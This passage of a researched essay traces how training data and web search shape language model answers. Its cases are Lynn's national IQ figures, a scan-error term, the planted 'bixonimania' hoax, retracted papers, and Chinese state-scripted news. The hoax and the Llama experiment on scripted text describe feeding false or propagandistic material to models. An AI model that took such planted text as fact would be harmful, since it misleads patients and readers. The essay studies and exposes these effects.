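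Kerche and colleagues attribute the intelligence ranking to the frequency of phrases such as "smart Finns" and "high-IQ Singapore" in web text. This is plausible, but OpenAI has not released the training corpus, so they could not count the phrases in it. The phrase "high-IQ Singapore" may itself come partly from Lynn, who put the country's average IQ at 108. His dataset could therefore have influenced the ranking by contributing to a stereotype, even if the model never learned the tables. The forced choice also discourages the model from answering that it has no good basis for comparison.

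Thin data should have a different effect. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) gave four models descriptions of survey respondents from 64 countries and asked how satisfied each person was with life. After adjusting for personal circumstances such as income and health, they found that countries' life satisfaction in the survey ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above it. In the models' predictions, most countries were within half a point of the United States. Mexico, Colombia and Peru scored well above average in the survey, but the models placed them level with the United States or below it.

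The errors were generally larger for countries with lower incomes and less internet use, which fits a shortage of relevant text. A stereotype that poorer people are less happy may explain part of the error for Latin America, but it doesn't explain why the differences between countries shrank overall. The models also don't seem to have copied one dataset. The responses came from the World Values Survey, a large, widely used international survey, and a model that had learned its national averages should have reproduced the differences better.

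Newer models have similar problems. *NaijaFacts* (2026) tested eight models' factual knowledge in English and found that they averaged about 30 percentage points lower on questions about Nigeria than on questions about Britain and the United States. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), GPT-5 and three other models estimated differences between societies that were only about half as large as those in a survey. In *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026), predictions were more accurate for richer countries and those with more internet access, although neither factor explained much more than a quarter of the variation in error for any model.

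If IQ estimates behave like these, a model with little data on Sierra Leone would give it a figure closer to those of other countries, not one as extreme as 45.07. An offline model that gave 45.07 would therefore probably have learned it from a specific source.

Wang's study shows why less distinctive answers are harder to trace. Wang gave two small open models the age and gender of real survey respondents and asked them to answer as those people would. Adding the respondent's country raised the median correlation between simulated and actual national averages from −0.03 to 0.52. Adding more personal details did not consistently improve it. Wang concludes that the models applied a single assumption to everyone from a country. That assumption could come from published survey results or from what people commonly say about the country, and Wang notes that the output would look the same either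 way.

### AI-written encyclopedias

Encyclopedias written by language models could put IQ figures that the models learned in training back on the web. LLMpedia, a research project, has published over a million articles that models wrote from memory. Its article *Richard Lynn*, by Llama 3.3-70B, mentions *IQ and the Wealth of Nations* and critics who call Lynn's work pseudoscience, so the model had learned about the book and the dispute. The article gives no IQ for any country, but a biography has little reason to list these figures, so their absence doesn't show that the model had failed to learn them.

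Articles of this kind are not a safe source for numbers. *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) verified only 74.7 percent of the claims as true in GPT-5-mini's articles on subjects that Wikipedia covers.

Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia that Elon Musk launched in October 2025, could mislead many more readers if it repeats the figures, but whether it does is still an open question. In *New Kid In Town*, a blog post from the week of the launch, Pollack (2025) praises Grokipedia's article on race and intelligence as "refreshingly frank" but doesn't quote any national IQs. Searching Grokipedia's country articles for distinctive numbers such as 45.07 would be a simple check. If an article printed one of Lynn's figures without naming him, and a developer later collected the page for training, a filter that looked for Lynn's name would miss it.

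## A nonsense term and an invented disease

If a chatbot gives Pakistan an average IQ of 80, the figure could have reached it by several routes, or the model could have generated it without it being in the training data. A phrase that hardly anybody had reason to write is much easier to trace. Researchers have traced two such phrases into language models' answers. One is the name of a microscopy technique that doesn't exist, and the other is the name of a disease that a Swedish researcher made up as a test.

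### From a bad scan to 22 papers

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is a meaningless term that sounds like a laboratory method because its parts are real. Scanning electron microscopy uses a beam of electrons to make an image, and biologists call bacteria vegetative when they are growing rather than dormant. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces the term to two papers from the 1950s in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*. Digitisation merged neighbouring columns of text in the papers, joining "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the other.

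The phrase appeared again in 2017 and 2019, in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers. This was probably an unrelated mistake, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase. Publishers reacted inconsistently. A Springer Nature journal retracted one paper, a contested decision, while Elsevier tried to justify the term before correcting another.

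Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* reports that a Russian chemist noticed the phrase in a 2022 paper and told Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraud in scientific papers. Magazinov found the merged columns. He suggested that language models had learned the phrase from the digitised text and that researchers had then used those models to help write their papers.

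### Dating the error by model generation

Snoswell and colleagues at Queensland University of Technology tested the first half of Magazinov's idea. They gave several models snippets of the 1950s papers and checked whether each continued with the nonsense term or with something sensible. This task is close to pretraining, so if a model strongly favours a phrase that makes no sense, its training corpus probably contained it.

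Google's BERT (2018) and OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) did not produce the term "vegetative electron microscopy". GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, produced it consistently. GPT-3 had no web search, so its completions came from what it learned in training. In an example from the later GPT-3.5, the 17 most likely completions all contained the term, and they were 2.2 times as likely as the next prediction. GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 still produced it.

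If an older model lacks an error and a newer one has it, the error probably entered the training data between the two. Kevin Witzenberger, one of the three researchers, told Freethink that "we know kind of when this must have happened". This dates only the error's entry into the training data, since the faulty text could have been on the web for years before a developer collected it.

A model that fails to produce a phrase may still have been trained on it. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, while the largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion, and larger models generally memorise more rare text from their training data. GPT-2 might have been trained on the merged columns without memorising the phrase. A fairer comparison would use models of the same size trained on different corpora.

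The case for Common Crawl as the source depends on elimination. BERT was trained on Wikipedia and books, and GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. For GPT-3, OpenAI added a filtered version of Common Crawl, which made up most of the new text, and GPT-3 was the first of the three models to produce the term. Common Crawl would also explain why a model from a different company makes the same error, since many developers use the archive. Snoswell and colleagues call it the "most likely vector", which seems fair.

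The link to Common Crawl is still an inference. GPT-3's corpus also included two collections of books that OpenAI has never described in detail, and Anthropic could have obtained the scanned journal from another archive. Finding the merged text in a version of Common Crawl that OpenAI used would be much stronger evidence. Snoswell and colleagues don't report finding it. They explain that the archive holds millions of gigabytes, too much for most researchers outside large technology companies to work with.

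The second half of Magazinov's idea, that models put the phrase into the papers, has less support. The completions show only that a model could have supplied the phrase, although Freethink writes that the Queensland team had "seemingly proven his theory right". The Iranian papers of 2017 and 2019 came out before GPT-3 existed, and later authors could have repeated the Farsi slip or copied the phrase from an earlier paper. The phrase became more frequent in the 2020s, as expected if authors were using chatbots, but nobody has shown how many of the 22 papers got it from one.

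Results from repeating the experiment on a current model would be harder to interpret. News articles about the phrase have now repeated it many times, so a model with a recent cut-off could have learned it from them. Many of these articles explain the mistake, and a simple keyword filter would remove them along with the texts that make it.

### The disease that Osmanovic Thunström made up

In the second case, a researcher planted the error on purpose and knew when she had done it. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, teaches students how language models work. She and her team invented bixonimania, a condition in which blue light from screens supposedly turns the eyelids pink. She told Scientific American that she wanted a case that "leaves breadcrumbs throughout the whole system" (*This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*).

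The term "bixonimania" first appeared in a Medium blog post on March 16, 2024, titled "How many people suffer from Bixonimania?" Two preprints (papers posted online before peer review) followed. The first, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), reached the preprint server on April 15 and went online on April 26. The second, *Bixonimania* (2024), went online on May 6 and described a randomised trial of blue light.

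A careful reader would see that both papers are fake. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser". Both papers thank the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for funding. The first reports that its software detected the disease with 92 percent accuracy and adds that this is impressive "as this entire paper is made up". The second reports recruiting "fifty made-up individuals". Both define blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, a range that runs from green to red.

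But most of the jokes are in the body of the papers. Apart from the wavelengths and some nonexistent skin types, the abstracts look like ordinary medical research, and neither includes a statement that the disease is invented. The abstract of *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* also gives a prevalence of "roughly 1 in 90,000 individuals". A chatbot that fetched only that abstract would have received the figure but missed the disclosure elsewhere in the paper.

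Chatbots soon described the disease as real. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* repeats several replies from April 2024 that the journalist Chris Stokel-Walker had reported in *Nature*. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT advised people on whether their symptoms matched it. Gadget Review's *AI Chatbots Confidently Diagnosed a Disease That Doesn’t Exist* dates Copilot's reply to April 13 and reports that Perplexity put the prevalence at one person in 90,000.

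| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 16, 2024 | First blog post |
| April 13, 2024 | Copilot calls bixonimania a rare condition |
| April 26, 2024 | First preprint goes online, with the figure of 1 in 90,000 |
| May 6, 2024 | Second preprint goes online |
| November 27, 2024 | A paper in the medical journal *Cureus* cites the second preprint |
| March 2026 | ChatGPT calls the disease probably made up, then real a few days later |
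| March 30, 2026 | *Cureus* retracts the paper |
| April 7, 2026 | *Nature* reports the experiment |
| April 10, 2026 | The server withdraws the second preprint |

### Which replies could have come from training

Copilot's reply came two days before the team submitted the first preprint and 13 days before that preprint appeared on the server, so the preprints can't explain the reply. Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* nevertheless says that chatbots treated the disease as real within weeks of the preprints' upload. If Copilot drew on the team's material at all, its source was the blog, which had been online for four weeks by then.

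Four weeks is far too short for the post to have reached a model through pretraining. A crawler would have had to capture the post, the archive to publish it, and a developer to filter the text, train a model on it, run post-training and release the result, which usually takes developers many months. But Copilot was part of the Bing search engine and could fetch the post as soon as Bing had indexed it.

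The small number of planted pages also makes search the more likely route. Osmanovic Thunström had expected the word not to turn up in chatbots because there were so few mentions of it. That was reasonable for answers learned in training, since Kandpal and colleagues found that models recall facts poorly when only a few documents contain them. But a search engine doesn't need many copies, because a search for a word that appears on only two or three pages will return those pages.

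Some replies may not have drawn on any source. Copilot's sentence began "Bixonimania is indeed", which sounds like agreement with something in the question. According to Smithsonian magazine, some replies came from asking about bixonimania by name and others from asking about discoloured eyelids and blue light, so the questions supplied either the disease's name or its supposed cause. A model can call an unfamiliar disease "relatively rare" without having read anything about it.

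Osmanovic Thunström described better evidence to Scientific American, a conversation in which the chatbot brought up the name itself. When she mentioned only pink eyelids, the chatbot suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania after she ruled those out and said she spent a lot of time in front of a screen and was thinking of buying blue-light glasses. No model would come up with that name by chance, so the chatbot must have got it from text about the disease. She doesn't say in the interview when the conversation took place or whether the chatbot had searched the web. If it was in spring 2024, the text almost certainly came from a search.

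Perplexity's figure is the easiest to trace to a source. *A.I.-powered chatbot Perplexity, backed by big names from Google and Meta* (Kahn, 2023) describes the product as a search engine with a chatbot interface. Perplexity's early version passed the top Bing results to GPT-3.5, which summarised them with citations, according to Sacra's *Perplexity*, a profile of the company for investors. The team had planted the number "one in 90,000", and Perplexity repeated it correctly, though someone who saw only the answer might assume that the model had made it up.

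The exact page Perplexity used is less certain, because accounts of its reply don't give the day. If it replied after April 26, the obvious source is the abstract of the first preprint. If it replied earlier, the source would have to be a blog post, and the title of the first post suggests that it may also have given a figure.

Osmanovic Thunström attributes much of the result to Common Crawl. She told Scientific American that most language models are built on the archive and "that is where it starts", and she took the replies as a sign that no filter had stopped her blogs and preprints. She also said that chatbots take in real-time information from the internet. Only this second explanation fits the dates of the April 2024 replies. Her experiment is good evidence that AI search products would present an openly declared hoax as medicine, but those replies are very weak evidence of what was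 in any training corpus.

By 2025, developers were releasing models with cut-offs after May 2024, so the corpora behind later replies could have included the blog posts, both preprints and a peer-reviewed paper. In that paper, *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) studied 250 patients with periorbital melanosis (POM), or dark circles around the eyes. In their discussion they wrote that "Bixonimania is an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and cited the second preprint. This sentence contains no joke, and it remained in the journal for 16 months.

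Osmanovic Thunström thinks the *Cureus* paper made models treat the disease as more credible. The paper may have done this through training or by giving search engines a better page to return, but she doesn't compare answers from before and after its publication. It cannot have affected the April 2024 replies, which came seven months earlier.

ChatGPT's answers in March 2026 are just as hard to attribute to a particular cause. Tangermann, citing *Nature*, reports that the chatbot first called bixonimania "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label" and a few days later said the disease was real. OpenAI could have changed the model in between, but random variation, different wording in the question or different search results would also explain the reversal.

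The method that Snoswell and colleagues used could settle whether any model has learned the disease in training. A researcher would run several models with downloadable weights offline, some with training cut-offs before March 2024 and some after. The prompt would describe pink eyelids and long hours at a screen without naming the disease. The older models should never produce the name, and if a newer one did, it would have learned the name in training. The test would work best on models with cut-offs before April 2026, because later corpora are likely to contain many articles about the hoax.

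The corrections of 2026 mainly affect retrieved answers for now. *Cureus* retracted the paper after *Nature* contacted the journal. The notice, *Retraction* (2026), mentions three irrelevant references, "including one reference to a fictitious disease", and says that the editors had lost confidence in the work. The paper's authors disagreed with the decision. The preprint server's notice, *Withdrawn*, gives "fabricated and non-authentic content" as the reason for removing the second preprint, and the first is also gone. A chatbot that searches the web may now find these notices instead of the claims.

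### Why a made-up number is harder to trace

Searching for "bixonimania" can show where a chatbot got the word. The team chose a word with no other use, so nearly every page that contains it traces back to the experiment, directly or through a copy. The number that came with the word is much harder to search for.

One reason is that the same rate can be written in several ways. One in 90,000 is also 0.0011 percent, or about 11 in a million. It equals some 3,800 patients in a country of 340 million people, and about 90,000 in a world of 8.1 billion. A writer could use any of these figures, and a search for the original wording would miss them. A search for "1 in 90,000" would also return pages about real diseases, lotteries and accidents unrelated to the hoax.

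A model can also arrive at a number by guessing. Suppose, for illustration, that a model that has learned the preprint's figure of 1 in 90,000 gives it 80 percent of the time when asked how common the disease is. A model that has learned only that the disease is rare guesses the same figure 2 percent of the time. The first model is then 0.80 / 0.02 = 40 times as likely to give that answer. If the two explanations seemed equally likely beforehand, the answer raises the probability that the model learned the figure to 40/41, or about 98 percent.

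If the hoax had used the rounder figure of 1 in 100,000, which the second model guesses 20 percent of the time, the ratio would fall to 4 and the probability to 80 percent. The chance of correctly guessing the disease's name is surely below one in a million, so the ratio for the name is at least 800,000.

A false number about something real is the hardest to detect. Suppose legitimate studies of a real eye disease had found a prevalence anywhere from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 200,000. If the team had published a false figure of "1 in 90,000", it would have looked like one more estimate. A doctor would have no reason to doubt it, and a model's answer that repeated it would seem well informed.

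A paper can also copy a false figure without the invented name that would identify it as false. Banchhor and colleagues copied the name of the disease and its supposed cause from the second preprint, which has no prevalence figure. If another paper had copied only the figure from the first preprint, perhaps as the share of people whose eyelids react to light, a search for "bixonimania" would not have found that paper. Retracted medical papers often leave behind false figures with no invented name to search for, because the drugs and diseases in them are real.

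## Retracted research papers

A journal's retraction notice may be the only public warning that a figure about a real drug or disease is false. Chauhan (2026) reports in *Dead Science Walking*, a position paper on AI systems that do research, that Retraction Watch's database has well over 50,000 entries. In tests from 2025 and 2026, language models seldom recalled retraction notices and often repeated the retracted papers' findings.

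### Why the notice seldom reaches a model

Many publishers, including those of *Nature* and the *BMJ*, issue a retraction notice as a separate article linked to the original, as MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) explains. A visitor to the journal's website can follow the link, but in pretraining the paper and the notice are separate documents among billions. Training on the notice makes the model more likely to produce the notice's wording, but it doesn't necessarily change what the model learned from the paper, since the two may share little more than a title.

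Authors also post their papers on preprint servers and other websites, where copies can stay online unmarked after a retraction. Other researchers keep citing retracted papers too. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* tracked 887 retracted papers on microRNAs, small molecules that help to regulate genes. About 70 percent gained new citations after retraction, and about 30 percent gained them faster than before. Each citing page can repeat the finding without a warning. *Artificial intelligence in the retraction spotlight* attributes such citations partly to unclear marking, notices that are hard to find and poor indexing in databases. These problems would also hinder a developer who wanted to remove the papers.

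Some training corpora contain papers that journals retracted only after the corpus was released. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) wrote questions about 91 such papers, which are in the open corpus Dolma and were retracted after 2024. OLMo 3, from a family of models trained on Dolma, answered 88 percent of one set of questions and 85 percent of another exactly right, but it was bound to do well because the researchers had used it to select the questions. Meta's Llama 3, which was not used to select them, scored 85 and 76 percent, though some questions were true-or-false or multiple-choice and therefore easy to guess. The dates are stronger evidence than the scores, because Dolma came out before the retractions and any developer who reuses that version trains on the papers as if they were still valid.

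### Three offline models and 161 retractions

For his offline test, Thelwall chose retractions that were likely to appear in the models' training data. The 161 articles came from a list of the retracted or questionable papers that had attracted the most attention in the news, on Wikipedia and on social media. He gave each model an article's title and abstract and asked whether the article had been retracted, why, and what the retraction notice said.

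| Model | Described as retracted | Described as not retracted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B (OpenAI) | 29 of 161 (18%) | 82% |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 25 of 161 (16%) | 84% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B (DeepSeek) | 19 of 161 (12%) | 88% |

All three models identified 14 of the same articles. Independent guessing at these rates would have produced fewer than one such match, so the correct answers were not lucky guesses. All three missed 125 others, so someone who consulted every model would have caught only 36, seven more than with GPT OSS alone.

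Thelwall found that even when a model correctly described an article as retracted, its detailed explanations were usually wrong, the journal's name was often wrong and the volume number was almost always wrong.

To measure false alarms, Thelwall asked the models the same question about 34,070 valid articles from eight journals of MDPI, an open-access publisher. Given titles and abstracts, the models wrongly called an article retracted 28 times and correctly called one valid 48,803 times, an error rate of about 0.06 percent. Given the full text, they made 55 false claims and gave 48,977 correct answers, an error rate of 0.11 percent. Nearly half of the full-text runs produced no usable answer, so these rates cover only the answers he could classify.

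The models invented retraction notices for some of the valid articles they wrongly called retracted. For one mathematics article, a model wrote a full notice that named the wrong journal and alleged copied text, equations and figures. Real flaws in the articles are unlikely to have caused these false alarms. When Thelwall asked the models to look for "clear errors", Gemma reported them in at least 97 percent of the articles it judged from each journal, yet it had falsely called only 15 full-text articles retracted.

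The test may understate what the models had learned about the retractions. The prompt called for an answer "from its title and abstract", and the models often responded that the text contained no sign of a retraction. They may have searched the supplied text instead of recalling anything. A prompt with only the title and a question about what had happened to the article since publication might have produced more correct answers.

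Models usually respond to a warning when it is in the text they are given. Three of the MDPI articles turned out to be retracted, with "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles, and the models recognised this in eight of nine full-text runs. Tay, in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?*, found a similar pattern in Undermind, an AI literature search tool, which often caught a retraction when its record of the paper had "RETRACTED" in the title and failed when the record did not. This suggests that the main problem is the missing label rather than a failure to understand what a retraction means.

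### How much to trust a model's answer

Suppose a reader asks an offline model whether a paper has been retracted. The value of the answer depends on three numbers: the base rate *b*, which is the share of such papers that are retracted, the detection rate *d* and the false-alarm rate *f*. If the model answers "retracted", the probability that it is right is

*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Chauhan suggests that about 0.2 percent of the papers in a broad literature search are retracted, but this figure is a rough assumption. Across Thelwall's three models, 73 of 483 answers about retracted articles were correct, a detection rate of 15 percent. The corresponding false-alarm rate for titles and abstracts is 0.06 percent.

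Among 100,000 papers, 200 would then be retracted, and a model would flag about 30 of them. It would also wrongly flag about 57 of the 99,800 valid papers, so about 35 percent of the 87 flagged papers would be retracted. That is much higher than the 0.2 percent among all papers and a good reason to check the journal's website, but most of the flagged papers would still be valid.

A "not retracted" answer from the model is very weak evidence. The model would give it for 170 of the 200 retracted papers, so the probability of a retraction would fall only from 0.20 to 0.17 percent.

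The 35 percent figure is probably too high for an ordinary paper, because the detection rate comes from famous retractions. If the models detected only 5 percent of obscure retractions, the figure would drop to about 15 percent.

People are more likely to ask about a paper they already doubt, which makes it more likely that the paper has been retracted but may also lead to more false alarms. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a 2025 test in which Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 papers. The list included 50 retracted and 50 valid papers by Joachim Boldt, the German researcher with the most retractions in Retraction Watch's ranking. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers and wrongly flagged almost 18 percent of Boldt's valid ones, compared with about 4.5 percent of valid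 papers by other authors named J. Boldt. The chatbots seem to have associated retraction with the author as well as with particular papers.

The table compares the two sets of rates, assuming a base rate of 10 percent for a doubtful paper and, generously, a 50 percent detection rate for Metze's chatbots:

| Paper and error rates | Base rate | Chance of retraction after "retracted" | Chance of retraction after "not retracted" |
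|---|---|---|---|
| Any paper, offline models | 0.2% | 35% | 0.17% |
| Doubtful paper, offline models | 10% | 97% | 8.6% |
| Doubtful paper, rates for Boldt's papers | 10% | 24% | 6.3% |

For a doubtful paper, the result depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. The 97 percent figure is based on the assumption that models mistake controversial valid papers for retracted ones as rarely as they make that mistake with ordinary MDPI articles, which seems unlikely given Metze's result. The 24 percent figure may be too low for a paper whose author has no other retractions.

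### Missing a retraction and relying on the finding

Thelwall's 2026 test measured only whether models could report retractions. A model that can report a retraction when asked may still repeat the paper's finding in answer to a different question, and a model that has not learned of the retraction may reject the finding, perhaps because other sources dispute it.

Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, also tested ChatGPT 4o-mini on the findings themselves. They used OpenAI's programming interface, so the answers almost certainly came from the model's training. They first asked it to rate the quality of 217 retracted or otherwise questionable articles, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 73 percent of the articles averaged at least 3 on a four-point scale.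 But the prompt hadn't asked about retractions, so the omission doesn't show whether the model had learned of them.

Researchers asked ChatGPT ten times whether each of 61 claims from retracted articles was true. Of the answers, 44 percent described the claim as true or probably true, 10 percent as consistent with research, 13 percent as partly true, and 1 percent as false. ChatGPT affirmed, for example, that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known species of cheetah. That species was described from a single forged fossil, and the journal retracted the article in 2012, more than a decade before the model's cut-off.

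ChatGPT consistently questioned or rejected five of the claims, three of them about COVID-19. This is weak evidence that information about those retractions influenced its answers, because plenty of other text disputes such claims. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that special safeguards for public-health topics may also have contributed.

In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) counted separately how often chatbots used a retracted paper and how often they recognized its retraction. For each of 93 retracted stem-cell papers, they asked ChatGPT-4o, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 which study had reached that paper's conclusion. ChatGPT based 74 answers on retracted papers and mentioned the retraction in 47. Grok used retracted papers in 69 answers, according to the results table, and mentioned the retraction in 32. Neither ChatGPT nor Grok called any of 20 valid papers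 retracted.

The correct answer to these questions was the retracted paper, so the failures are the answers that named it without warning that it had been retracted, about 27 for ChatGPT and 37 for Grok. DeepSeek used a retracted paper only once, but it invented references in 82 of its 93 answers, so the low count isn't evidence that it avoids retracted papers. Yao and colleagues don't report whether the chatbots could search the web, so the answers may have come from training data, web searches or both.

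Retrieved answers have the same problem when the tool's database lacks the retraction notice. For *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues asked nine free AI tools five questions about each of 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. In two of the questions, they asked for an overview or relevant articles on the paper's topic, without naming the paper. Microsoft Copilot included the retracted paper without a warning for 2 of the 15 topics, ChatGPT 5 for 3, and SciSpace, a tool built for researchers, for 8. ChatGPT 5 did best overall, answering all five questions correctly for 8 papers. SciSpace and two other research tools did not answer all five correctly for any paper.

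Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that some research tools rely on databases that are not regularly updated with retractions. Tests of one tool, Consensus, support this. When MIT Technology Review asked it questions based on 21 retracted papers in June 2025, it cited 18 of them without a warning. Consensus cited only five in August, after the company added retraction data to its search engine. All these systems are older than the leading models of late 2026, which may do better.

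### When a retracted finding is still true

Defenders of the models can point out that a retracted finding may still be true, for example if the paper was retracted for plagiarism. Thelwall and colleagues accept this for plagiarism, duplicate publication and ethical violations, but not for fraud and serious mistakes, which remove the evidence for a result. *Post retraction citations in context* describes a 2007 article on biomarkers in cancer research that its journal retracted because it contained sentences copied from another paper. Other papers have cited it more than a hundred times since.

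Sometimes a journal retracts a paper and publishes a corrected version. The papers that Labenbacher and colleagues tested include a 2013 trial that found fewer heart attacks and strokes among people on a Mediterranean diet. The journal retracted it in 2018 because of flaws in how some participants had been assigned to diets, and published a reanalysis with similar results. Labenbacher and colleagues still count a mention of the 2013 paper as an error if it doesn't note the retraction. This is reasonable for a test of citations, but such an error doesn't mean that the tool misled anyone about diet.

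The reply is weaker for the 61 claims put to ChatGPT, because Thelwall and colleagues left out articles retracted solely for duplication or ethical violations. Even so, the cheetah claim was the only one they could show to be false, and many of the others were too complex or too general to check. Two-thirds of ChatGPT's answers wholly or partly endorsed a claim, but this share measures how often it supported claims from retracted studies, not how often it was wrong.

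The numbers in a retracted paper can also be wrong even when its finding is true. One of the 61 claims was that green coffee extract reduces obesity. Suppose, for illustration, that the retracted study reported a loss of 8 kilograms and a later, sound trial found a loss of 1 kilogram. A model that learned the 8-kilogram figure would be right that the extract reduces weight, but its estimate of the effect would be eight times too large.

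## State-controlled news in training data

Government-scripted news does not get retraction notices, and there is much more of it online than retracted research. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues argue that state control of the press already affects what commercial language models write, because the models' training corpora contain the resulting text. The researchers could not inspect those corpora or retrain the models, so they relied on six smaller studies. They searched an open corpus for state-scripted text, tested whether commercial models had memorised it, and trained a small model on it. They also compared commercial models' answers in Chinese and English, repeated the comparison with real users' questions, and extended it to 37 other countries. They accept that no single study is decisive.

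### Scripted text in an open corpus

The Publicity Department of the Chinese Communist Party sends newspapers scripts to print. Some of the same researchers had previously identified 530,694 articles from 2012 to 2022 that newspapers had probably printed on central orders. The researchers added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users Chinese leader Xi Jinping's political doctrine. They call both collections state-coordinated media.

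The researchers then searched the roughly 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training corpus derived from Common Crawl. They counted a document as a match if its similarity to a state-coordinated article, measured by shared five-word sequences, was at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. To check this threshold, two research assistants read a sample of document-article pairs. Among pairs just above the threshold, one assistant judged that 86 percent involved copying, and the other judged that 95 percent did.

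About 3.1 million documents (1.64 percent) matched, roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia's own site. Between 3.28 and 23.98 percent of documents that named political leaders and institutions matched, depending on the keyword. Documents about soccer or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news websites, so a developer who excluded state outlets by web address would keep most of this text. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotech company and a machine manufacturer. Most matching pages shared passages with articles rather than reprinting them whole, and Waight and colleagues think the main cause was standard official phrasing that had spread across the Chinese internet. A page can therefore match because it repeats the usual wording about a party congress, even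 if its author never saw a government script.

### Phrases that commercial models had memorised

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training corpora, so the researchers tested what the companies' models had memorized. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases distinctive of state-coordinated media and 1,000 distinctive of the rest of Chinese CulturaX. They gave five models the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether each model's ending nearly matched the original.

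The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the state-coordinated phrases. These rates are high given that models can reproduce only a small part of their training data. An earlier study that the researchers cite put that share at about 1 percent for a six-billion-parameter model. The models completed the state-coordinated phrases at least as often as the ordinary web phrases.

Because official language is formulaic, Waight and colleagues tested whether the models could have simply guessed how the state-coordinated phrases ended. They looked up how each ten-word opening continued in a sample of CulturaX, and found only one continuation for 44 percent of the ordinary openings but for only 6.5 percent of the state-coordinated ones. Guessing should therefore have been easier for the ordinary phrases. The models also reproduced some randomly chosen three-sentence passages from widely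 reprinted scripts, which is better evidence that whole articles were in the training data.

### Training Llama 2 on three kinds of Chinese text

A model can memorise a government's slogan without becoming more favourable to that government. The ideal test of whether state-coordinated text makes a model more favourable would be to train two large models on corpora that differ only in that text, but this would cost far too much. Waight and colleagues instead used Llama 2 13B, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters and downloadable weights. Its original corpus had very little Chinese text, so it probably included almost no Chinese state-coordinated media.

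The researchers made three copies of Llama 2 and continued pretraining each one on a different Chinese corpus, saving a version after every 6,400 training examples, up to 64,000. They then trained every saved version, along with the original Llama 2, on the same 6,706 mostly English instructions so that it could answer questions. The original with only this instruction training served as the base model. They asked each version 144 political questions about China in Chinese, and OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each answer with the base model's and chose the one more favourable to China. If GPT-4o chose a version's answers 50 percent of the time, that would mean no difference from the base model.

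| Added corpus | What it has in common with the scripted news | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted news | | Scripted text makes answers more favourable |
| Unscripted news from state-controlled newspapers | Language, broad topic, year and length | Any state-controlled news on similar subjects would have the same effect |
| Random Chinese web pages, with state-coordinated text removed | Language and length | Any Chinese text, or any extra training, would have the same effect |

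After the model was trained on 6,400 scripted examples, nearly 80 percent of its answers were more favourable than the base model's. Unscripted newspaper articles and random Chinese web pages also made answers more favourable, but by less. The smaller effect of the unscripted articles shows that the events Chinese newspapers covered in those years can't explain the whole shift. Additional Chinese text can't explain all of it either, since the random pages had less effect than the scripts, though their results suggest that it accounts for part.

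The models answered the question "Is China an autocracy?" differently. The base model and the model trained on random web pages both answered yes. The model trained on unscripted news answered no and described China as a hybrid system. The model trained on scripts answered that "China is a democratic country".

The matching used topics as broad as "business and finance" or "local politics", so the scripted articles may have contained more about national leaders than the unscripted ones did. The unscripted articles also came from newspapers under state control, so the comparison measures the effect of scripting, not of state control as a whole. A fourth corpus, of independent Chinese-language reporting on the same events, might have shown how much critical text offsets the scripts, but there was none.

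The shift was largest when the researchers asked in Chinese. It was also strong in Japanese, which shares many written characters with Chinese, and weaker in English. A repeat with the newer Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results.

One of *Nature*'s anonymous referees objected that the experiment was nothing like commercial training, in which state text is a small fraction of a huge and varied corpus, and that a small model trained on little else was bound to shift. Waight and colleagues replied that state text makes up quite a large fraction of the material on leaders and institutions, but they agreed that the experiment is only suggestive. They also point out that Llama was trained on the Chinese text late in the process, and models tend to retain late text better. The experiment is good evidence that scripted news can change a model's answers, but it gives little idea of how much such news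 has changed the answers of GPT or Claude.

### The same questions in Chinese and English

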